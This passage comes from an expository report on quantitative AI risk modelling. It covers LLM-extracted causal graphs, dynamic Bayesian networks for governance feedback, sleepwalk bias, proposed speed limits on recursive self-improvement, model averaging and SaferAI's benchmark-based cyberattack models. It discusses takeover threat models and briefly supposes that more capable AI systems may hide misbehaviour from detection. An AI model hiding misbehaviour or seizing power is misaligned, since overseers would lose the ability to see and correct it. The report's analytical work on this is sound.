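| Irma, irrelevant posts | 0.58 | 100% | 28% |
| Harvey, relevant posts | 0.66 | 66% | 37% |
| Harvey, irrelevant posts | 0.41 | 47% | 13% |

When given the irrelevant posts about Irma, GPT-5.5 drew only correct arrows, but they all came from its prior knowledge of hurricanes rather than from the posts. An extracted graph can therefore be accurate about the world but misrepresent its source. Another LLM, Grok 4.3, refused to draw a graph from the irrelevant posts about Harvey but drew one from those about Irma.

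With AI risk, an LLM trained on many arguments that instrumental convergence leads to power-seeking might add that link to the graphs of two authors, even if one never mentions it and the other rejects it. The two would then seem to agree more than they do. There is no official report to check the graphs against, although each author could correct their own.

Missing arrows are also a problem. Each one implies a conditional independence, but an author who doesn't mention a link hasn't said that there is none. AMTAIR's Carlsmith network has arrows between only 29 of its 253 pairs of nodes, so it implies many conditional independences, whereas Carlsmith's own chain implies none.

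Variation between LLMs can also look like disagreement between authors. In *The Agentic Leash*, Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026) had two LLMs map the same newspaper essay about AI by Henry Kissinger and colleagues. Gemini produced 15 nodes and ChatGPT produced 20, with 11 in common. If each LLM had mapped a different essay, a reader could have mistaken the 13 nodes that appeared in only one map for differences of opinion. Before comparing authors, researchers could run the software several times on each text to see how much variation to expect.

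Panda and colleagues make the LLM quote the text for every arrow, which helps a reviewer spot invented arrows. But a quotation may show only that the author discusses two things together, and the results from Saklad and colleagues suggest that textual support is an easy standard to meet. Adding links that the text doesn't state can be useful if that is the declared aim. In *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery*, Allein and Moens (2026) ask LLMs for the missing steps between a cause and an effect, and check the links against 1,560 scientifically validated causal pairs. AMTAIR could allow both extracting stated links and adding unstated ones by marking each arrow and number as stated, implied or supplied by the LLM, much as Pilditch colour-coded the entries in his tables.

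## Feedback loops and governance that adapts

Many arguments about AI governance describe a loop in which more capable AI causes incidents, incidents lead governments to adopt rules, and rules change how fast AI becomes more capable. Neither the MTAIR map nor standard Bayesian networks, including AMTAIR's graphs, can represent this loop directly. Jackson and colleagues note that the extensions that allow feedback need many more parameters.

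### Why a loop breaks the arithmetic

If a graph has a loop, multiplying one entry from each node's table may give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose governments adopt rules if and only if there is an incident, and incidents happen if and only if there are no rules. The graph then has an arrow in each direction between "incident" and "rules". For every combination of states, at least one of the two table entries is zero, so every product is zero and the total is 0%.

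The story itself is consistent. An incident in 2027 leads to rules in 2028, which prevent an incident in 2029. The contradiction appears only because one node stands for incidents in different years.

A model of a single period can include some reactions. Pilditch's incentive node, for example, covers people who decline to deploy an AGI they can see is dangerous. But it can't represent a government that changes the rules for later systems after an earlier one goes wrong.

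### A copy of every node for each period

A dynamic Bayesian network has a copy of each node for every period, with arrows that run from earlier periods to later ones. A feedback loop becomes a path that runs forward in time and never returns to the node where it started, so the ordinary formula applies again.

Suppose each period has three yes-or-no nodes: whether AI is highly capable, whether there is an incident, and whether strict rules are in force. Capability depends on the previous period's capability and rules, which takes four probabilities. Incidents depend on current capability, which takes two. Rules depend on current incidents and the previous period's rules, which takes four more. Each period needs 10 probabilities, except the first, which needs only 5 because nothing precedes it. Ten periods need 95. With three states per node, each period after the first would need 42.

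An analyst can cut the 95 to 15 by using the same tables for every period after the first. This assumes that governments will react to an incident in 2035 as they would in 2027, and that a given set of rules will slow AI research by the same amount in both years. Both assumptions are doubtful if AI transforms politics and research in the meantime. The example also assumes that lawmakers don't react to incidents from earlier periods. If they do react to those from the previous period, the rules node gains a third parent and its table doubles in size.

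If the probabilities are themselves uncertain, the analyst also has to consider how they vary together. Someone who overestimates governments' willingness to act in one period has probably overestimated it in the others too. Jackson and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of parameters. There are 105 pairs among 15 parameters, and 4,465 among 95. Most current models treat the parameters as independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified.

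The length of each period also matters. Jackson and colleagues describe cyberattacks in which attackers and defenders respond to each other for hours, days or weeks, while both sides' general practices change from month to month. A network with one copy per year would miss all of this, as well as any reaction to a takeoff that lasted six months. Shorter periods fix this but need more copies, and the analyst has to estimate what happens in a week instead of a year.

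### An incident as a cause and as evidence

Even two periods are enough to show how a missing node can reverse a conclusion. In this invented example, an AI incident happens in the first period with probability 30%. Governments then regulate with probability 60% if there was an incident and 10% if there wasn't. In the second period, the probability of catastrophe is 10% without regulation and 2% with it. The risk after an incident is

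0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 5.2%,

and the risk without one is

0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 9.2%.

An incident is apparently good news, because it makes governments act.

But this network is a chain, so once we know whether governments have regulated AI, learning about the incident doesn't change our estimate of the danger. That is hard to believe, since serious harm caused by an AI system is evidence that AI is difficult to control.

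We can add a node to the network for whether alignment is hard, with a 50% probability that it is. If it is hard, the chance of an incident is 50% and the unregulated risk of catastrophe is 18%. If it is easy, these are 10% and 2%. Regulation still cuts the risk of catastrophe to a fifth. The comparison now comes out the other way, even though the overall probability of an incident is still 30% and the overall unregulated risk is still 10%.

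| | After an incident | Without an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that alignment is hard | 83% | 36% |
| Risk if governments don't regulate | 15.3% | 7.7% |
| Probability of regulation | 60% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 8.0% | 7.1% |

The incident makes regulation more likely, which cuts the estimated average risk by nearly half. It is also evidence that alignment is hard, which doubles the estimated risk without regulation. The second effect is slightly larger, so the incident raises the overall estimate. If governments regulated after more than about 67% of incidents instead of 60%, an incident would again lower it.

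If we already knew how hard alignment was, an incident would lower the estimated risk, from 16.6% to 9.4% if alignment is hard and from 1.8% to 1.0% if it is easy. When we don't know, an incident raises the estimate, because most incidents happen where alignment is hard. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The original 5.2% and 9.2% are still correct for interventions. The risk would be 5.2% if something caused an incident regardless of how hard alignment was, and 9.2% if something prevented an incident without making alignment easier. For example, if developers concealed every incident, the news would report none and governments would always regulate at the lower rate of 10%, yet the overall risk would rise from 7.4% to 9.2%.

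An analyst could get the correct forecasts without the alignment node by drawing an arrow straight from incident to catastrophe and changing the table to match. But the incident itself would then be a cause of catastrophe in the network, which would wrongly imply that concealing incidents makes a catastrophe less likely.

The same confusion affects regulation, which cuts the risk to 20% of what it would otherwise be. The risk is 2.6% in worlds where governments regulate and 8.9% in worlds where they don't, so regulation seems to cut it only to about 30%. The effect looks smaller than it is because governments regulate more often when alignment is hard.

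With more periods, the network could also learn from a lack of incidents. Three periods without one would lower the probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 15%. This update is reasonable only if a dangerous system would cause visible incidents. If more capable systems are better at hiding misbehaviour, the chance of a visible incident falls as the danger grows, and the network needs an arrow from capability to detection.

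### Governments that choose

So far, regulation has been a chance node, with probabilities for what governments will do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objects to thinking about AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI. An influence diagram can represent some of those choices as decision nodes.

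For a decision node, the analyst looks for the best policy instead of assigning probabilities. A policy specifies an action for everything the decision-maker might have observed. In the two-period example, regulation lowers the risk of catastrophe by 12.3 percentage points after an incident and by 6.2 points without one. If a government considers regulation as bad as an 8-point increase in that risk, it should regulate only after an incident. If it considers regulation less bad than a 6.2-point increase, it should regulate without waiting to see whether an incident happens.

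The decision node also makes the version without alignment difficulty look odd, because regulation in that version lowers the risk by 8 points whether or not an incident has happened. A well-informed government would therefore have no reason to react to an incident.

Policies grow even faster than probability tables. Over ten periods, a government that considered the full record of incidents would need an action for each of 2,046 possible records, compared with two actions if it looked only at the current period. The analyst also has to put catastrophe and the cost of regulation on the same scale, a value judgement that an ordinary network doesn't require.

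Decision nodes have a more basic drawback for forecasting, because they show what a government should do given its aims and information, and real governments may do something else. Developers and governments also have different aims, so a diagram with a decision node for each becomes a game, in which the best choice for one depends on what the others choose.

### Simulating the loop

System dynamics, another way to model feedback, represents quantities such as capability and strictness of rules with equations for how each one changes. A computer calculates the next period from the current one and repeats. Here is a minimal invented version, where C is capability, g is its growth rate without rules, and S is the strictness of the rules, from 0 (none) to 1 (a complete halt):

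next C = C × (1 + g × (1 − S))

Capability starts at 1, and S is a tenth of capability, so the rules halt progress when capability reaches 10. If the rules react late, S is a tenth of capability four periods earlier, and there are no rules for the first four periods. The table gives the level at which capability stops growing.

| Growth per period without rules | Rules react at once | Rules react four periods late |
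|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 27 |
| 100% | 10 | 105 |

A delay that is harmless when a technology grows slowly can make the same rules useless when it grows quickly. If the rules react at once, the growth rate affects only how soon capability reaches 10. If they react late, capability overshoots, and doubling the growth rate makes it stop almost four times higher.

Safety standards will probably adapt with a delay. In their work on cyber risk thresholds, Jackson and colleagues observe that the people exposed to an involuntary risk usually don't control it, and that public opinion takes time to force a change in standards.

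The model has few parameters, but its equations are strong assumptions. Nobody knows whether governments tighten rules in proportion to capability, or do nothing for years and then act all at once. The model also produces a single path, so getting a probability takes a Monte Carlo simulation, and updating that probability on new evidence takes further work.

Agent-based models simulate each developer and government separately, with its own rules of behaviour. They can represent a race in which every developer would slow down if the others did, but none wants to be first. The modeller has to specify how each participant behaves, but there is little data on how AI companies behave in a crisis.

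Jackson and colleagues also consider keeping the model static and replacing it often. That avoids the extra parameters, but participants in their workshop feared that a field with so few resources couldn't keep up with new risks. Maintainers would have to review the model's arrows as well as its numbers. Each new version can also reflect only changes that have already happened, but a forecast for 2040 has to include reactions that are still to come.

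### Sleepwalk bias

A forecaster who leaves those reactions out may be showing sleepwalk bias, which the builders of the 2023 model warned about. The term comes from Schubert's *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). Its examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, and forecasts of disaster from the Y2K bug.

Schubert suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. People also confuse predictions with warnings, which describe what will happen if nobody acts. In the example with the alignment node, the warning is the 10% risk if governments never regulate, and the prediction is 7.4%. The gap is wider after an incident, when the warning is 15.3% and the prediction is 8.0%.

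Publishing a prediction can change what people do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the unregulated risk is 10%, regulation cuts it to 2%, and the probability of regulation is five times whatever risk the forecasters publish. If they publish 10%, the probability of regulation is 50% and the true risk falls to 6%. If they publish 6%, the probability of regulation is only 30% and the true risk is 7.6%. Only an estimate of about 7.1% is still correct after people have responded to it. As Schubert points out, optimistic predictions can defeat themselves, just as pessimistic ones can.

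Readers of the essay replied with examples of disasters that people failed to stop, including the First World War, which followed a diplomatic crisis of more than a month, and the sinking of the *Titanic*, which took over two and a half hours. These cases don't refute Schubert's claim, which is that people expect sleepwalking more often than it happens. But examples can't establish how often it happens. One reader suggested collecting a representative sample of predictions and checking them, and admitted that this would be hard. Another doubted that the peaceful end of the Cold War, after several near-launches of nuclear weapons, counts as seeing a disaster coming and avoiding it.

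Schubert's list of conditions that make sleepwalking into disaster more likely is more useful to a modeller than the general claim. People may fail to act because the disaster arrives too fast, they can't observe it clearly, or more immediate concerns crowd it out. They may also see it coming but fail to prevent it, because conflict or free-riding prevents cooperation or because the problem is harder than they thought. Advanced AI could meet all of these conditions.

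The conditions affect different numbers in the two-period example. Conflict or inattention lowers the 60% chance of regulation after an incident. If the problem is harder, regulation cuts the risk by less than four fifths. If takeoff is fast, some rules come too late. If half do, the risk rises from 8.0% to 11.7% after an incident, but only from 7.1% to 7.4% without one. A general discount for sleepwalk bias would hide these differences, and it would be largest where a fast takeoff makes it least appropriate.

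AI developers can take precautions before something goes badly wrong. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said that no safety or security incident was behind the decision. The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A network in which only incidents lead to precautions would not have predicted this delay. However, it was a short delay by one company, so it is weak evidence of how a group of competitors or governments would behave.

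### A speed limit triggered by progress

Amodei's November 2026 proposal for legislation contains a feedback loop that a modeller could draw. One of its five principles is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A developer that creates a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would initially be 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially, according to the passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

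The natural time step for this loop is one generation of models, because yearly steps would be too coarse to show a 60-day wait. Each generation needs nodes for the model's capability, whether the advance is large enough to trigger the wait, how long the wait lasts, how quickly the developer builds the next model, and how far safety research gets in the meantime. Arrows from these nodes lead to the next model's capability and safety. The rule doesn't require an incident to happen first, so it could work even if dangerous systems gave no visible warning.

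The effect of the wait depends on how much AI speeds up research. The Straits Times reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Suppose a new generation would take 12 months without this help, all the help comes from the newest model, and people keep working at their normal speed during the wait.

| Speed of research with AI help | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
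|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 6.2 months | 7.5 months |
| Ten times as fast | 1.2 months | 1.6 months | 3.9 months |

The rule therefore has little effect while AI help is modest and a much stronger one as self-improvement accelerates, as a speed limit should. But the table overstates the delay, because developers could keep using their older models during the wait. They might also avoid triggering the rule by making several small advances instead of one large one, so the trigger node needs an arrow from the developer's strategy as well as from capability.

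The 14-day column shows the wait Anthropic has voluntarily adopted. Häggström objects that it delays AI progress very little. If Anthropic loses the ability to stop its AI after six more generations, and no progress happens during the waits, the total delay is 84 days. If research continued at half speed during each wait, as in the first row of the table, the delay would be only about 42 days. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

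The gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 suggests another arrow, from competition to the length of the wait. The Straits Times attributes the shorter period to investor pressure and the need to keep up with rivals. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company speeds up the whole field, but argues that it can also move others towards safer practices. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that the safety standards are still inadequate.

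Progress in AI thus gives an agency a reason to lengthen the wait and rival developers a reason to shorten their own. A model with one developer and one government would leave out the competition between developers and make the loop look more stabilising than it is. A legal minimum would limit how far competition could shorten the wait, but only for the developers the law covers.

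## Uncertainty about which graph is correct

Structural uncertainty is doubt about which nodes and arrows belong in the graph. Better numbers can't fix a model that leaves out competition between developers, for example. The distributions that Bates and Pilditch put around their inputs cover only doubt about the numbers.

### What a wider distribution leaves out

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a graph covers only power-seeking AI and gives a 5% risk of catastrophe. Competition between companies with well-behaved AI could also cause a catastrophe, with an independent probability of 10%, but the graph has no path for it. The total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or 14.5%. If the analyst widens every input's distribution but keeps its mean, the graph still gives 5%, because no input concerns competition.

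Ord and colleagues describe the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, whose designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The bomb produced 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Being less certain about the reactions they had included would not have added the missing one to the model.

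An analyst can account for omitted causes by adding a leak probability, as in the noisy-OR rule. In the example above, the leak would have to be 10%, but nothing in the graph implies that figure. A leak also raises the estimate without showing what anyone could do about the extra risk.

### Different graphs, same observations

Even plentiful data may not show which graph is right, as with a chain and its reverse. In another invented example, half of all AI developers allow outside audits. Each year 10% of the audited developers have a serious incident, compared with 30% of the others. In one graph, an arrow runs from audits to incidents, because auditors find faults in time to prevent incidents. In a second graph, the arrow is reversed, because developers who have had an incident keep auditors out. The second graph fits the same data if its tables give a 20% chance of an incident, a 25% chance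 that a developer allows audits after an incident, and a 56% chance that it allows them if there has been no incident.

Both graphs give the same probability to every combination of audits and incidents. But if a government makes audits compulsory, the incident rate falls to 10% in the first graph and stays at 20% in the second.

For larger graphs, *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021) gives a simple test of whether two directed acyclic graphs imply the same conditional independences. They do if and only if they connect the same pairs of nodes, ignoring direction, and have the same colliders whose parents have no arrow between them. If several such graphs are consistent with the observations, the effect of an intervention is "non-identifiable" without further assumptions, according to *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025).

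A regulator could settle the question about audits by requiring them for a random half of developers and comparing the two groups. Nobody can run such an experiment on the later nodes of an AI risk graph, such as humanity's loss of power, and there are no past catastrophes to observe. The choice of structure therefore depends mostly on argument.

### Four ways to draw AI risk

Each premise in Carlsmith's chain is a point where events could turn out well, so the chain suits people who think humanity has many ways to reduce the risk, even if nobody yet knows which will work.

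A survival chain lists conditions that must all hold to *avoid* catastrophe. For its 2023 model, MTAIR considered adapting one from the report *Three Pillars for Avoiding AGI Catastrophe*, whose pillars are technical alignment, deployment decisions and coordination. Nate Soares supports this structure by arguing that many groups are working on AGI and any one of them could cause a catastrophe. In his view, somebody would have to build an aligned AGI and quickly use it to stop the others to end the danger.

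The main objection to a survival chain is that people have survived earlier threats without meeting a full list of conditions in advance. Suppose each of the three pillars has an independent 70% chance of holding. A survival chain treats all three as necessary, so it puts the chance of survival at 34%. If humanity instead has an even chance of surviving when one or more pillars fail, the overall chance is 67%. Participants in the PIBBSS workshop thought that Carlsmith's chain was biased towards optimism, but that simply replacing it with a survival chain would introduce the opposite bias.

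The 2023 model's builders also proposed a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument: somebody builds a suitably advanced AGI, alignment is too hard, and a misaligned system then takes over. A long chain tends to leave out alternative routes, and merging Carlsmith's last three premises into one restores some of them. For example, his figures for those premises multiply to 24.7%, which excludes any takeover that happens without a trillion dollars of damage first. If a quiet coup has a 10% chance in worlds without such damage, the merged figure becomes 28%, and the overall risk rises from 5.1% to 5.8%. But a three-step graph has no node for a warning incident or the response to it, so it can't be used to assess policies that work through them.

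The last structure covers structural risks, which are catastrophes without any power-seeking agent. The PIBBSS participants found these missing from Carlsmith's chain. The case for including them is that the other three structures give them no probability. They are harder to draw because their causes are diffuse and the graph may have no single end event, like a takeover.

### Averaging over graphs

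Someone unsure which graph is right can combine their answers by model averaging:

P(C) = ∑ P(M) × P(C | M)

Here C is catastrophe, M is one of the rival models, P(M) is the probability that M is the right one, and the sum runs over all the models. Taking this sum is equivalent to adding a root node whose states are the rival graphs. The weights on the inside and outside views in the 2023 model work similarly.

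Suppose an analyst gets a risk of 5% from the catastrophe chain, 60% from the survival chain and 20% from the three-step version, and gives them weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The average is

0.5 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 20.5%.

The survival chain supplies 12 of the 20.5 percentage points with only a fifth of the weight. Other weights give very different answers.

| Catastrophe chain (5%) | Survival chain (60%) | Three-step version (20%) | Average risk |
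|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 20.5% |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 28.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 41% |

Starting from the original weights, moving 0.1 from the catastrophe chain to the survival chain adds 5.5 points. Doubling the catastrophe chain's own estimate, from 5% to 10%, adds only 2.5. Months of work refining the six premises could therefore change the answer less than a small change to the weights.

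An equally weighted average depends on how the analyst lists the models, so equal weighting isn't neutral. If somebody publishes a second survival chain that also gives 60%, the average rises from 28% to 36% without any new evidence about AI.

The formula also assumes that exactly one of the models is right, which doesn't fit these structures well. The three-step version is a coarser description of the process in Carlsmith's chain, so both could be correct. Someone who gets 5% from one and 20% from the other should look for the alternative routes or inconsistent answers that explain the gap before averaging. Structural risks and power-seeking AI are separate routes to catastrophe that exist alongside each other, so they belong in one graph, joined by an OR gate. Averaging the 5% and 10% in the first example with equal weights gives 7.5%, but the total risk is 14.5%.

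### Why averaging works for the weather

Weather forecasters can estimate the weights from outcomes. In *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005) did this for two-day temperature forecasts in the Pacific Northwest. Their ensemble was a set of five forecasts for the same event, made by running one weather model from different starting data. They corrected each forecast for its usual bias, put a bell curve around it, and took a weighted average of the five curves. Each forecast's weight was the probability that it would be the best of the five, estimated from forecasts and observed temperatures over the previous 25 days.

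The unprocessed ensemble was overconfident. The temperature should have fallen between the lowest and highest of the five forecasts about 67% of the time, but it did so only 29%. After averaging, the 90% intervals contained the temperature 90% of the time. In one case, the forecasts for a town in Washington state ranged from about 11°C to 19°C, and the temperature was 19.5°C, above all five forecasts but inside the 90% interval.

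The observations also showed which forecasts were redundant. Three of the five started from the same US agency's data and correlated with one another at 0.95 to 0.98. One of them was the third most accurate member of the ensemble but got a weight of only 0.03, because it added almost nothing to the other two. The University of Washington soon dropped it.

For AI risk, the weights given to different graphs are still opinions, because there is no record of 25 catastrophes and near misses to score the graphs against. The absence of an AI catastrophe so far hardly helps to choose between graphs that all place one in the future.

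Earlier events could help show which graph is correct if the graphs gave them different probabilities. In the three-model example, suppose the chance of no serious AI incident before 2030 is 80% under the catastrophe chain, 20% under the survival chain and 50% under the three-step version. If no such incident occurs by then, Bayes' rule changes the weights to 0.68, 0.07 and 0.25. The average risk falls from 20.5% to 12.5%, provided the risk within each model stays the same. But neither Carlsmith's chain nor the three-step version has a node for smaller incidents. Both would need predictions about such incidents before anyone could use the outcomes to compare the models.

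### The chance that the argument is flawed

Model averaging assumes that at least one graph on the list is correct. The formula from Ord and colleagues can account for the possibility that none is, because it separates the risk if an argument is sound from the risk if it is not. An analyst who assigns a 20% chance to every graph being wrong would revise the 20.5% estimate to 17.4% if the risk in that case is 5%, or to 26.4% if it is 50%.

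Correcting for the chance that the argument is flawed can change an AI risk estimate a lot, even when the estimate is moderately high. Ord and colleagues expect the correction to matter little for such estimates, perhaps changing 10% to 10.001%, which is right for an argument with a very small chance of being flawed. Based on how often journals retract papers, they suggest that a typical scientific paper has more than one chance in a thousand of containing a serious flaw. The chance is surely much higher for an AI risk graph, because it concerns technology that doesn't exist yet and experts disagree about the graph's basic structure.

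They calculate the chance that an argument is sound from the chances of an adequate theory (T), an adequate model (M) and correct calculations (C):

P(sound) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

For an AI risk graph, the theory might include instrumental convergence, and the model would be the nodes, arrows and probabilities. An analyst who is 80% confident in the theory, 60% in the model and 95% in the calculations should be only 46% confident in the argument as a whole. The calculations deserve some doubt too, since AMTAIR's output for Carlsmith's argument contains probabilities that contradict each other.

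Expert review doesn't reliably find structural flaws. The safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York, relied partly on the fact that natural particle collisions have not destroyed the Earth. This argument overlooked a selection effect, because if the Earth had been destroyed, no one would be here to observe it. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out the flaw. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still extremely low, at less than one in a trillion per year.

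A second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument fails. If two independent arguments each have a 30% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 9%. But if they share an assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, and other, independent flaws bring each argument's total chance of being flawed to 30%, the chance that both are flawed is 21%. The second argument then reduces the risk much less than an independent one would.

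### Agreement on what to do first

Participants in the 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling largely agreed that the field should expect to keep several models. One reason is that different decisions need different models. Jackson and colleagues write that a regulator deciding whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold needs precision near the threshold, while someone choosing between safety measures needs an accurate account of causes. They also see an ensemble of models as perhaps the most defensible way to handle deep uncertainty. If models built on different assumptions give similar estimates, confidence should rise, and if the estimates differ, modellers learn which assumptions matter most.

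Averaging models doesn't remove an omission they all share. If each model gives a lower bound on risk, so does their average. Workshop participants thought that many current methods in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only a fraction of the ways AI could cause harm.

Jackson and colleagues are more hopeful about rankings of interventions. Two models might give very different estimates of the damage from AI but rank interventions A, B and C in the same order by how much they reduce it. For someone deciding what to fund, that order could matter more than the size of the risk.

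Epidemic modeling provides some evidence for this. Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, asked 16 groups to model four policies for reopening workplaces in a US county of 100,000 people during the COVID-19 pandemic. The groups submitted 17 models, then revised them after discussing the first results, which cleared up several misunderstandings, such as how to count the days that workplaces were closed. The final estimates of infections varied widely, but the models generally ranked the policies in the same order. Staying closed for six months led to the fewest infections (a combined median of about 8,500) and opening at once led to the most (about 48,100). *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* describes similar agreement among models of Ebola and foot-and-mouth disease.

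However, the COVID-19 study didn't test whether the ranking was correct. Shea and colleagues compared the results with deaths in 84 real counties, where the median was 48, against 73 in the combined projection. All 84 had stayed closed, so the comparison checks the estimate for one policy and not the ranking of the four. Agreement between the models was also to be expected, since in almost any epidemic model fewer contacts mean fewer infections. Other evidence strongly supports that assumption, but few assumptions in AI risk models are as secure. The ranking also reversed when the goal was to minimise the days that workplaces stayed closed, so agreement on a ranking requires agreement on the goal.

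Philosophers have debated the same question about climate models. Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, concludes that agreement among current models does not establish that a prediction is likely to be true. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, point out that research groups share literature, data and ways of representing physical processes, which is one reason for caution. Dethier largely accepts Parker's conclusion but argues for an exception when the hypotheses exclude each other. This could favour rankings, because A and B can't both be the better intervention, whereas "the risk is above 1%" and "the risk is above 5%" can both be true.

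The value of agreement between models depends on how independent they are. Suppose two models each have a 70% chance of identifying the better of two interventions, and both rank A higher than B. If their errors are independent, and A and B seemed equally promising beforehand, the chance that A is better is 84%. If the second model just repeats the first model's assumptions, the chance is still 70%.

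A shared assumption can produce agreement on rankings, as this invented comparison of three interventions shows. Each figure is the reduction in risk from an intervention, in percentage points.

| Graph | Alignment research | Incident reporting | Limits on competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe chain | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Survival chain | 15 | 8 | 5 |
| Structural risks | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The two chains differ greatly on the size of each benefit but give the same ranking. In this example both include only catastrophes from misaligned AI, so their agreement is no evidence that misalignment is the main danger. The graph of structural risks reverses the ranking, because aligned systems can still serve companies whose competition causes the harm. A majority vote across the three graphs would favor alignment research two to one, but it would count the assumption shared by the two chains twice.

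The published models of AI risk have a similar problem. Bates adapted Carlsmith's premises, the 2023 MTAIR model multiplies their probabilities, and Pilditch borrowed several of Carlsmith's numbers. If all three favoured the same intervention, their agreement would be much weaker evidence than agreement among three groups that started from different accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe.

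## Networks for single threats that take in test results

Since 2025 some modellers have modelled one kind of harm at a time, instead of trying to put every route to catastrophe in one graph, and have connected their graphs to results from tests of AI systems. A narrow graph leaves less doubt about structure, since experts agree much more about how a ransomware attack unfolds than about how humanity might lose control of AI. Regulation also creates demand for such models. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers are to estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define them. Modellers started with cyberattacks, which are common enough to leave records.

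### From a scenario to a yearly loss

The most detailed examples are nine models of AI-aided cyberattacks that the research organisation SaferAI published in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. SaferAI built them in six steps, beginning with the choice of scenarios. The team combined types of attacker, target and attack, and kept the combinations that were common, realistic and likely to get worse with AI. The scenarios range from amateurs sending phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states. In two pairs, the scenarios differ mainly in the size of the target, to show whether AI helps attackers take on larger victims.

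The second step breaks each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The probability of success is itself a product of several stages, taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. The third step estimates every factor for a world where attackers get no real help from AI. For ransomware gangs that target small companies, the result is

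10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

SaferAI checked this baseline against known ransom payments. If all ransomware groups earned as much per person as these ten, they would collect about $600 million a year, compared with recorded payments worldwide of $813 million in 2024. This supports the ransom part of the estimate, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated damage, and the rest is the victims' cost of recovery.

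In the fourth step, SaferAI looked for test results that could indicate how much an AI system would help attackers. It reviewed more than 20 benchmarks and chose Cybench, which consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. In the fifth step, experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular benchmark task. In the sixth, SaferAI fits distributions to these estimates and combines them in a Monte Carlo simulation.

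### How a benchmark score enters the network

Each benchmark is a root node, whose state is the hardest task the AI can solve. Its arrows lead to the factors it is supposed to inform. If B is the relevant benchmark result and sᵢ is success at stage i, then

P(attack succeeds) = ∏ P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B).

Conditioning only on the previous stage keeps the questions for experts short. It is exact if success at any stage requires success at all the earlier ones, and an approximation otherwise.

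When a new AI system comes out, an analyst sets the benchmark nodes to its scores and reads off the new damage estimate. The experts have already given estimates for each score level, so the analyst doesn't need to consult them again. If the score is uncertain, the analyst can spread probability over several levels. With invented numbers, a 70% chance of a level that implies $100 million of damage and a 30% chance of one that implies $400 million give an expected $190 million. The network can't be used to infer an AI's abilities from a wave of successful attacks, because SaferAI specified only enough probabilities to calculate the chance that an attack succeeds.

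Converting a score into a level is awkward because AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. SaferAI used LLMs to rank 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest. The best agent it knew of had solved five, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. These ranks sum to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 sum to 105, so SaferAI treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. This rule adds ranks as if they measured amounts of skill. An agent that solved only the hardest task would count as able to solve the nine easiest.

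The human experts had rated only five tasks per benchmark, so their levels are even coarser. For late-2025 AI, SaferAI used a BountyBench task that its report ranks 13th in one place and 16th in another. If 16th is right, the task is too hard under the team's own rule. The next easier task the experts had rated ranks 3rd, so their estimate may assume too much skill.

### The nine experts

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine accepted. They worked on one scenario, the ransomware attack on a small company. The work took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. Each expert had to consider 50 combinations, made up of five benchmark tasks for each of ten factors. For each combination, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence that the truth lay between those values, and their reasons. SaferAI didn't ask about stages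 that had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

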